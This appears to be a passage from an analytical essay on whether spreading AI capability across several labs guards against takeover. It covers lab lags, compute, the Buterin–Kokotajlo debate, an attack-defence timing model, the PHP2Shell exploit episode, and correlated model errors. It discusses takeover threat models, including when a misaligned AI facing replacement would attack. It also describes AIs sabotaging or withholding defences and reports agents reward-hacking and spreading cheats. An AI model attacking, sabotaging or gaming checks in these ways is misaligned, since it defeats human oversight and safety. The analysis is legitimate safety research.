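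The gap between the United States and China is larger. CAISI puts the usual American lead at about eight months, and CFR cites estimates of about seven. These largely overlap with the figures for open-weight models, because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open and the strongest American ones closed. Publishing weights does not itself cause the lag. Raschka found the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one, so American companies that publish weights are further from the frontier than Moonshot is.

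CFR thinks the American lead may be growing, because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. The measurements don't yet clearly show the lead growing, but they don't show it disappearing either, despite the attention each strong Chinese release receives.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these lags are measured from a model's public release, so they understate the true lag by however long the laboratory had the model before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and releases it in March. If an open-weight model matches it in July, the public lag is four months, but the company had the capability six months before outsiders could download an equivalent.

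Some systems never reach the public. Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research as unreleased and has no score for it. It warns that its estimate may be too low because closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka makes the same point about private models.

The gap between a leader's best internal system and the best model that anyone can download is therefore at least as large as the public lag, apart from errors in the tests. This doesn't hold for the gap between two closed laboratories, because both hold models back and the one that appears to be behind might just be slower to release.

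This weakens the evidence for the first premise more than the size of the correction suggests. A misaligned AI could act while its developer was still testing it, and a company that wanted to seize power would have no reason to release its best model before trying. If laboratories began holding models back for six months instead of two, the public lag could stay at four months while the true lag rose from six to ten, and outsiders would see no change.

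### From months to ratios

Four months sounds short, but what matters is how much stronger the leader becomes in that time. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every d months and that the follower repeats the leader's progress L months later. The leader is then always ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a human. It estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. A follower trailing by that factor would succeed half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

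The factor is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

At today's doubling times, even a follower seven months behind has a good fraction of the leader's ability. If progress became four times as fast while the published lag stayed at four months, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16.

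The ratio also depends on what is measured, and neither of the following measures shows who would win a conflict. With an eight-month lag, Mozilla's doubling time implies that the leader can handle tasks 2.7 times as long as the follower can. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

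Mozilla's figures also include an estimate that is more encouraging for followers: open-weight models have a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The formula above would then overstate the leader's future advantage, because it assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. But a small difference between two fitted trends is a poor basis for a forecast, and AISI's finding that the gap in hacking has held steady since July makes parity that soon seem less likely.

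Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead turns into a larger and larger ratio. He thought the worst case was a sudden jump, in which whoever first finds some great improvement uses it to find all the others before anyone else can. He doubted that competitors would stay close to one another in that case.

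A follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader could still end up far weaker. Suppose capability is 1/(T − t), which grows slowly at first and without limit as the date t approaches T. No real technology could follow this curve to the end, but AI that helped to build better AI might follow something like it for a while. On this curve, the leader is 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable as a follower L months behind. With a four-month lag, the leader is 1.2 times as capable 20 months before T, twice as capable four months before and five times as capable one month before.

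AI progress has already included some modest jumps. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and describes a cycle in each. A frontier laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. An average lag combines the weeks after a jump with the months when followers have nearly caught up. The widest gap matters more than the average for judging whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a leader that meant to use its advantage would act when the gap was widest.

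In the past, followers have been able to catch up because ideas spread and the leader did nothing to stop them. If followers still take a few months to imitate each advance but the advances get larger, they would be much weaker relative to the leader when the gap is widest. Progress shows some signs of accelerating. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2's record score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. It was also about 15 points above OpenAI's best score from April, whereas a rate of 14 points a year would have added about 8 over that period. Part of that rise could be an artefact, since Epoch's scores for older models have moved by several points as new results came in.

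### Equal models and equal power

Two parties with identical models could still be very unequal. The one with more computing capacity can run more copies, run them for longer, and try more experiments when developing the next model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries used all of that capacity to run the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

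The gap between companies can be wider still. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. This makes it more surprising that Z.ai's models are only months behind. An estimate based on models alone also leaves out computing, which may be the leader's largest advantage.

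Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's weakness. The best closed model completed the simulated network attack in seven of ten attempts. If attempts were independent, two would give it about a 91% chance of at least one success. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten and would need 22 attempts for about the same chance, so a party using it with 11 times the computing power might do as well. In a real network, though, its failures would probably alert the defenders, which the simulation did not model. Repetition also helps only with tasks that a model sometimes solves. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the code in the browser tests, and running more copies might not have changed that.

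Followers generally have less computing capacity and weaker models, but cheap models reduce the disadvantage. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 DeepSeek runs therefore cost as much as one Claude run, although DeepSeek's model got less far. CAISI found smaller savings when it compared models of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than a small OpenAI model, depending on the benchmark.

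Shares of computing capacity could also change quickly. The amount added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so roughly half of installed capacity is less than nine months old. Whoever buys most of the chips sold over the next two years will have most of the capacity, regardless of current shares.

The gap is much wider for private individuals than comparisons between laboratories suggest. Epoch AI lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of earlier frontier models within a year or less. Someone relying on such a card would therefore be up to a year behind the frontier and could run very few copies of a model, while a company has whole data centres. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but most people would have to rent computers to run them.

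## Whether rivals can stop an attack in time

A rival only a few months behind the leading AI could still be too late to stop an attack, depending on how long the leader needs to prepare it and how long the rival needs to build a defence. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin argued that defenders have better prospects than people often assume. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world, and in mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

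### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date.

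Much of Buterin's case concerns disease. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The result depends heavily on these guesses. A year earlier, Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that air filtering might halve the spread of an imaginary plague in which each person infects 18 others, or do somewhat better. If it only halved the spread, all three measures together would still leave each person infecting two others, and the plague would keep growing.

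Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks defences can be useful without being good enough to win. If an attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to try it. For defences on this scale to work, he sets three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
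2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks local security could hold or fail, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or choose locally developed and open-source systems. He admits he is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security experts. He wants a more fragmented media and AI assistants that are loyal to their users, so that people can resist manipulation. In a short crisis, he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have such assistants.

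These preconditions require more than several AIs of similar strength. Even if ten laboratories had equally capable AIs, every police force in the world could still depend on one company's software, and an attacker who controlled that software would meet little local resistance.

### Objections from Kokotajlo, Demski and Davidson

Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack if it prepared carefully, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big to overcome once AI was improving very fast, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier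 and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He considered that unlikely because he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

Kokotajlo also expected fewer rivals than Buterin did. He imagined the leading companies spending 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors, until almost all new technology came from one American and one Chinese centre of power. If those two made a deal, they could shut everyone else out.

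He granted that Buterin's preconditions might prevent a sudden and total defeat, but he did not accept that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. A French power grid that no AI can hack is of limited use if France must fight robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that independent local security was supposed to prevent any one AI from commanding such a force. He doubted that AI-run police could match an AI-run national army, although he thought the American government might want several companies to supply the army's AI.

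Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked who would build the defences. In AI 2027, the best AIs belong to a single coalition, and any advanced defence would have to come from them. If a defence threatened the takeover, these AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. A second-strongest AI therefore helps Buterin's argument only if it is on the defenders' side.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo answered that the omission would rarely look damning. He said experts could list reforms that OpenAI should make to prevent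 a concentration of power, but most people would not conclude that OpenAI was evil because it hadn't made them. Finnveden thought the comparison understated a company's leverage over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he expected its leaders to trust it and only a few junior employees to worry. Davidson himself doubted that a company would go to so much trouble.

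Davidson also disputed the importance of a six-month lag. He argued that building physical infrastructure and carrying out an AI takeover would both take years, so a defender could be six months behind and still respond in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. One missing product proves little about what people would do in an emergency, but it illustrates that somebody has to want a defence, pay for it and get people to use it, even when it is technically feasible.

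### A race between attack and defence

In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present a simple model of this kind of race. It has two AIs, a leader that attacks and a follower that defends. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. The model uses four lengths of time:

- T, the time each AI takes from first existing to being free to act and able to attack or defend;
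- AT, the time the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack;
- DT, the time the follower needs to plan and put in place a defence;
- LT, the follower's lag.

If the clock starts when the leader comes into existence, its attack is ready at T + AT and the follower's defence at LT + T + DT. T appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

AT < LT + DT.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two sets of example values. Read as days, and counted from the day the leader is first able to act, they work out as follows:

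| | Defence in time | Defence too late |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag (LT) | 15 days | 60 days |
| Time to attack (AT) | 30 days | 6 days |
| Time to defend (DT) | 3 days | 3 days |
| Attack ready | day 30 | day 6 |
| Defence ready | day 18 | day 63 |

The paper treats these values as averages with a spread of one to three days. The leader then has about a 0.3% chance of winning in the first case and is almost certain to win in the second. A faster defence would not save the follower in the second case, because the attack arrives 54 days before the follower can begin to defend itself. Even a follower with no lag loses if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence, so keeping rivals close to the leader protects them only against attacks that take longer.

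The inequality also helps with the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader needs 2 months to plan a conquest and 24 to build the robots for it, so the attack comes in month 26. A follower six months behind that also needs 2 months to plan, but only 12 to build, has its defence ready in month 20. If the defence also takes 24 months to build, it is ready in month 32, six months too late, because slow construction has delayed both sides equally. If the attack needs no construction and takes only 2 months, a follower six months behind can't stop it. Davidson's argument works for takeovers that require more building than the defence does. A war fought with robot armies might be one of these, but an engineered disease probably isn't, since the defenders would have to do most of the building.

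Some of the model's simplifications favour the follower. In the model, a defence completed in time always works, however much stronger the leader has become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which relative strength matters more. In it, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month head start would then have a superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that the model suits fights between AIs better than fights between AIs and humans. One successful hack might disable an AI, but disempowering humanity would probably require something closer to a conventional war.

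### When an attack is worth the risk

In the basic model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose, which makes it possible to examine Buterin's claim about deterrence. Let p be the leader's own estimate of its chance of winning. Let V be the value it places on winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. Attacking is the better choice if pV + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently if

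p > (N − F)/(V − F).

An AI that already has most of what it wants and would lose it all in a failed attack (V = 100, N = 80, F = 0) should attack only if its chance of winning is above 80%, so even patchy defences could deter it. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon (V = 100, N = 10, F = 5) needs a chance of just over 5%. Buterin's argument is about the first kind of AI, and Consensus-1 fits because it already runs most of the economy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a leader will usually be nearer to the second kind, since holding back gives its rival time to catch up and attack. They expect that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

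Someone has to be able to impose that penalty. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that an AI in control of the surface could ignore a few survivors in a bunker and bomb them if they came out. An attack that killed 95% of people would be a partial failure, but the attacker would lose little if the remaining 5% could not strike back. A patient AI might also respond to deterrence by waiting until its chances improved. The delay would help the defenders only if they strengthened their defences faster than the AI strengthened its attack.

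More rivals make an attack less attractive. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each of nine rivals has only about a 39% chance of defeating all nine if the outcomes are independent, though the chance could stay close to 90% if all nine share a weakness. According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack and more reason to prepare a defence, because an unseen leader might strike first. Laboratories' secrecy about unreleased models makes the real capability lag hard to measure, but it might therefore discourage an attack by an AI that can't see what its rivals have.

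### Fields that favour attack or defence

A field is offence-dominant if attacking is easier than protecting at equal resources, and defence-dominant if protecting is easier. The balance can change as both sides put in more effort. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with software flaws, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that they find different ones, and the attacker gets in. A defender who finds and fixes 90 still loses about two times in three to an attacker who finds ten, because the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. A defender who finds and fixes all 100 is safe. In practice, the two sides' discoveries overlap more than they would by chance, especially if they use the same AI to search, and the overlap helps the defender.

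Buterin expects software to reach that last stage. If only attackers had a superhuman bug finder, they would do great damage, but if everyone had one, developers would run it on their code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to exploit. He expects some flaws to survive, because people struggle to specify what they want and because companies will go on writing careless code where security doesn't matter much. He doesn't expect such flaws in the systems that keep people alive. If millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't make that code secure, he argues, they would be much less powerful than AI 2027 supposes. This part of his argument directly supports distributing AI power, because it depends on defenders having tools as good as the attackers'.

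Human bodies are harder to defend than software. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, observed that developers can quickly change almost anything about a vulnerable program, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. Doctors have to work indirectly, for instance by using vaccines to train the immune system. Buterin proposes changing people's surroundings instead, with clean air and early detection. That could work against many diseases at once, but people have to install the equipment building by building, whereas millions of machines can download a software fix. Meanwhile, a disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, as Amodei has stressed.

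Wiblin also asked Buterin about an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argues that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that even one resulting technology that strongly favours attack could cause human extinction or destabilise the world. Safety would then require luck in every field. Buterin replied that fields that favour defence can compensate for those that favour attack. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He added that good cybersecurity would rule out every takeover scenario in which the AI has to hack something.

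His second example is stronger than his first, and it suggests that strong defences in one field compensate for weak ones in another if an attack has to get through both. Secure software can stop an attacker who needs to hack a laboratory to release an engineered disease, but it can't help people who have already caught the disease. Suppose that a takeover requires three steps, such as hacking a laboratory, deceiving its staff and releasing a weapon, and that defenders have an even chance of stopping each step. If the chances are independent, the takeover succeeds one time in eight. Now suppose that any one of three weapons would be enough, again with an even chance of stopping each. An attacker who tries all three succeeds seven times in eight.

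Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Buterin than cannons. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, despite progress in other fields. Countries have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation, which is easier to maintain among a few nuclear states that can identify one another than among thousands of possible attackers. A balance of power among AIs could fail in the same way if one field strongly favoured attack and a weapon from that field were sufficient on its own. Equally strong parties might still be unable to protect themselves, and each additional party with access to the weapon would be another that might use it.

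Buterin thought that mature technology might be reasonably good for defenders, but that rapid jumps on the way there could disrupt existing defences and tempt people to attack. Software security in late 2026 provides evidence about both claims.

### Software security in 2026

The best evidence for Buterin's long-run view comes from formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property and a computer checks the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, and the seL4 operating system kernel alone required 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and in some cases fixed them before completing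 the proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes.

A test of that kind can miss an input that an attacker finds. A proof covers every input within its scope, so for those inputs the defender no longer has to find each flaw before the attacker does. But the scope is limited. Some of the proofs, for example, show that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't rule out memory errors on larger inputs, other kinds of mistake, or errors in software that uses the library differently.

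Proofs also offer a partial answer to Demski. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof if they can trust the program that checks it, which can be far simpler than the AI. A misaligned AI could still avoid proving anything about the systems it meant to attack. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, argued that a superintelligence could also exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what it had proved. Both tactics are easier to guard against than sabotage hidden in an ordinary program, because the checker and the statement of what is proved are much smaller and easier to inspect.

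AI can make old software flaws dangerous without anyone changing the code. This helped cause an emergency in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, turned two flaws that were more than ten years old into working attacks and reported them to PHP's maintainers. Defenders who rank flaws by what attackers can do today may therefore have to redo the ranking whenever attackers get better tools.

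The maintainers released the fixes on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) adds that several security companies had seen attempts before the release. In the model's terms, the attackers' preparation took at least four days less than the defenders', and the gap was wider for anyone who was slow to update. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators spending release day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Many servers were running outdated versions.

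Yet the defenders mostly avoided disaster. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and on 30 October Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether "Black October" deserved its name or whether the security industry overreacted. A quick defence could explain the lack of a catastrophe, but so could an exaggerated threat or attackers who were less capable than the defenders feared. In any case, the attackers' four-day head start did not give them a decisive win, although it would have in the model.

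AI has made it faster to find flaws, write attacks and write proofs, but installing fixes still depends on organisations that may not know what software they run. A friendly AI as strong as the attacker's would have saved the PHP operators little time unless it already had access to their servers and permission to change them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders a head start through automatic detection and repair, which would provide that access in advance. But a single system that could repair every server would also be an attacker's most valuable target. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over top-down defences and use them to attack, so he prefers to make each potential victim harder to harm.

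## Whether many AI systems would fail together

Distributing AI power is supposed to leave some AIs on humanity's side even if others go wrong. The protection this gives depends on how many systems must be misaligned before humans lose control, and on whether systems tend to go wrong for the same reasons. Depending on the assumptions, five AIs can be far safer or far more dangerous than one.

### Three rules for catastrophe

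Suppose each of n AI systems is misaligned with probability p, independently of the others. If a single aligned AI is enough to protect people, a catastrophe requires all n to be misaligned, which has probability p^n. If the AIs are equally strong and the larger side wins, a catastrophe requires a misaligned majority. The probability of that is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of n. If one misaligned AI can do irreparable harm whatever the others do, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Which formula applies varies by field, since one misaligned AI is enough only where attack is much easier than defence.

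The table compares the rules for p = 0.2 and n = 5. In the last column, there is a 50% chance that all five systems share one outcome, either all misaligned or none. Otherwise their outcomes are independent.

| What a catastrophe requires | One system | Five independent systems | Five partly linked systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |
| A majority misaligned | 20% | 5.8% | 13% |
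| At least one misaligned | 20% | 67% | 44% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody knows p for future AI systems, or how closely linked they will be.

Even under the majority rule, adding systems helps only if each is more likely than not to be aligned. If each system independently has a 60% chance of being misaligned (p = 0.6), the chance of a misaligned majority is 68% with five systems and about 93% with 51. Someone who thinks alignment will usually fail should therefore expect adding systems to increase the risk under this rule.

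Correlation between systems raises the risk most when disempowerment requires all of them to be misaligned, which is also the case where distribution seemed most effective. The risk rises about 300-fold, from 0.03% to 10%. Even with 500 systems it would still be 10%, because they would all share an outcome half the time, and that outcome would be bad one time in five.

If one misaligned system is enough to disempower humanity, correlation lowers the risk from 67% to 44%. On average, one in five systems is still misaligned, but the failures tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that no system is misaligned and also more likely that all of them are.

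All three rules treat the systems as equally strong. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* drops that assumption and examines when the other AIs could shut down one that has gone out of control. If the others can't combine their strength, only a stronger AI can stop it, so the risk is the chance that the strongest AI goes wrong. Extra AIs don't help in that case, and they do harm if more capable AIs are harder to align. If the others can combine their strength perfectly, extra AIs almost always help.

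For cases in between, the essay multiplies the combined strength of M defenders by M^(−c), where a higher c means they work together less effectively. With c = 0.5, nine equal AIs are only as strong as three. The essay then simulates many combinations of assumptions, giving each AI an average 5% chance of going out of control. When the AIs' capabilities are fairly close, the probability of catastrophe is almost certainly at most 15% with ten AIs and 1% with 200. When capabilities have had longer to spread out, probabilities above 10% remain quite likely even with 200. Having many AIs is therefore a poor substitute for having followers close to the leader. The essay also assumes that the AIs' capabilities are independent, and ignores the possibility that several out-of-control AIs work together.

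### How alike today's models are

Researchers can't yet measure whether models share hidden aims, so most of the evidence is about shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

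Choosing models from different companies removes little of this overlap. In the HuggingFace data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate at which two models' wrong answers coincided, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. The wrong answers of two typical models that shared neither still coincided about 40% of the time. Accuracy mattered more. According to the Helm regression, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers would coincide about 74% of the time.

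Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Being rejected by every firm resembles a catastrophe that happens only if all systems fail. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom independent human recruiters would also have rejected, so shared errors can't explain the whole difference.

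Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and otherwise unrelated, will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance. A simple measure of similarity is therefore

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

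If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

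Shared blind spots are a problem for plans in which AIs check one another, because an overseer with the same blind spots as the system it oversees will miss the mistakes that most need catching. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

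Newer studies mostly find substantial overlap in the errors of leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined AI judges that choose the better of two answers. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. When n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts gives about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. The six frontier judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they gave about as much information as 1.9 independent judges.

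The overlap was greater still in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, where the questions may have been easier or harder. Events that nobody could foresee also give all forecasters similar errors, so some of the correlation doesn't come from the models.

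*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It scored how far models deviated from the desired response on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. A group of models with much worse scores had an average correlation of 0.90. With 62 tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36, still far below the 0.74 between them in the forecasting study. The similarity between two models can evidently vary a lot with the kind of task.

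Correlations between pairs of systems can also understate how often every system fails at once. Suppose three systems each fail half the time. In one world, four cases are equally likely: no system fails, or one of the three possible pairs does. In a second world, four different cases are equally likely: all three systems fail, or only the first, only the second, or only the third does. Any two systems' failures are uncorrelated in both worlds, yet all three never fail together in the first world and do so a quarter of the time in the second.

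Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, the models behaved more like the partly linked systems in the table than like systems whose similarities can be captured pair by pair. Chen concludes that the gains from combining models come from choosing ones that fail on different questions, not from adding more models.

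The case for distribution requires other AI systems to be close enough to the leading system in capability to resist it, and not to share its flaws. If stronger models are also more alike, these requirements may conflict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges, so a weaker model can be a useful second opinion, but it might be much less useful for resisting a stronger model.

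Worse AI systems that fail separately can be safer than better ones that fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five systems each have a 5% chance of being misaligned and share an outcome 80% of the time. The chance that all five are misaligned is about 4%. If five worse systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned but share an outcome only 10% of the time, that chance is about 2%. The better systems are safer under the majority rule, since the chance that at least three are misaligned is about 4% for them and 7% for the worse systems.

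### What makes systems alike

The most obvious link between AI systems is shared training data. Developers use much of the same public text, so many models can learn the same common falsehood or bad pattern of reasoning. Some links are harder to trace. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

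Shared methods could matter more for alignment. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using an unusual architecture might not be enough to make mistakes more varied. Neither result shows what causes the similarity. But if every laboratory relies on roughly the same alignment techniques, as Amodei has warned, their systems could fail together even if none copied another.

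Suppose the common techniques have an 80% chance of working well, in which case each system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a 20% chance of working badly, in which case each system has an 80% chance of being misaligned. Each system still has a 20% chance of being misaligned overall. But the chance that all five are misaligned is 6.6%, about 200 times the figure for independent systems, and the chance that a majority are misaligned is 19%, compared with 20% for a single system. Trying different approaches to alignment would help, but adding more laboratories that used the same approach would not.

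Training one model on another's outputs links the two directly. A developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of a stronger or cheaper one, which can pass on mistakes and habits along with skills. Goel and colleagues studied a version of this in which small models labelled the training examples for larger ones. The larger models gained new knowledge from these labels. But among questions that the small model got wrong and the larger one could learn to answer from correct labels, the larger model still got 72% right when trained on the small model's labels. This suggests that a flaw can weaken as it passes from one model to another, although a misaligned goal may spread differently from errors on a language test.

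Systems that start out different can also become alike while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents told that passing the visible tests was enough cheated in the first round. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

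The habit carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when shown an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did. These agents were finding shortcuts on set tasks, not plotting against anyone. But a calculation that treats each system's behaviour as fixed would not capture how one badly behaved system helps lead a majority to behave badly.

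### Break-ins and cheating in 2026

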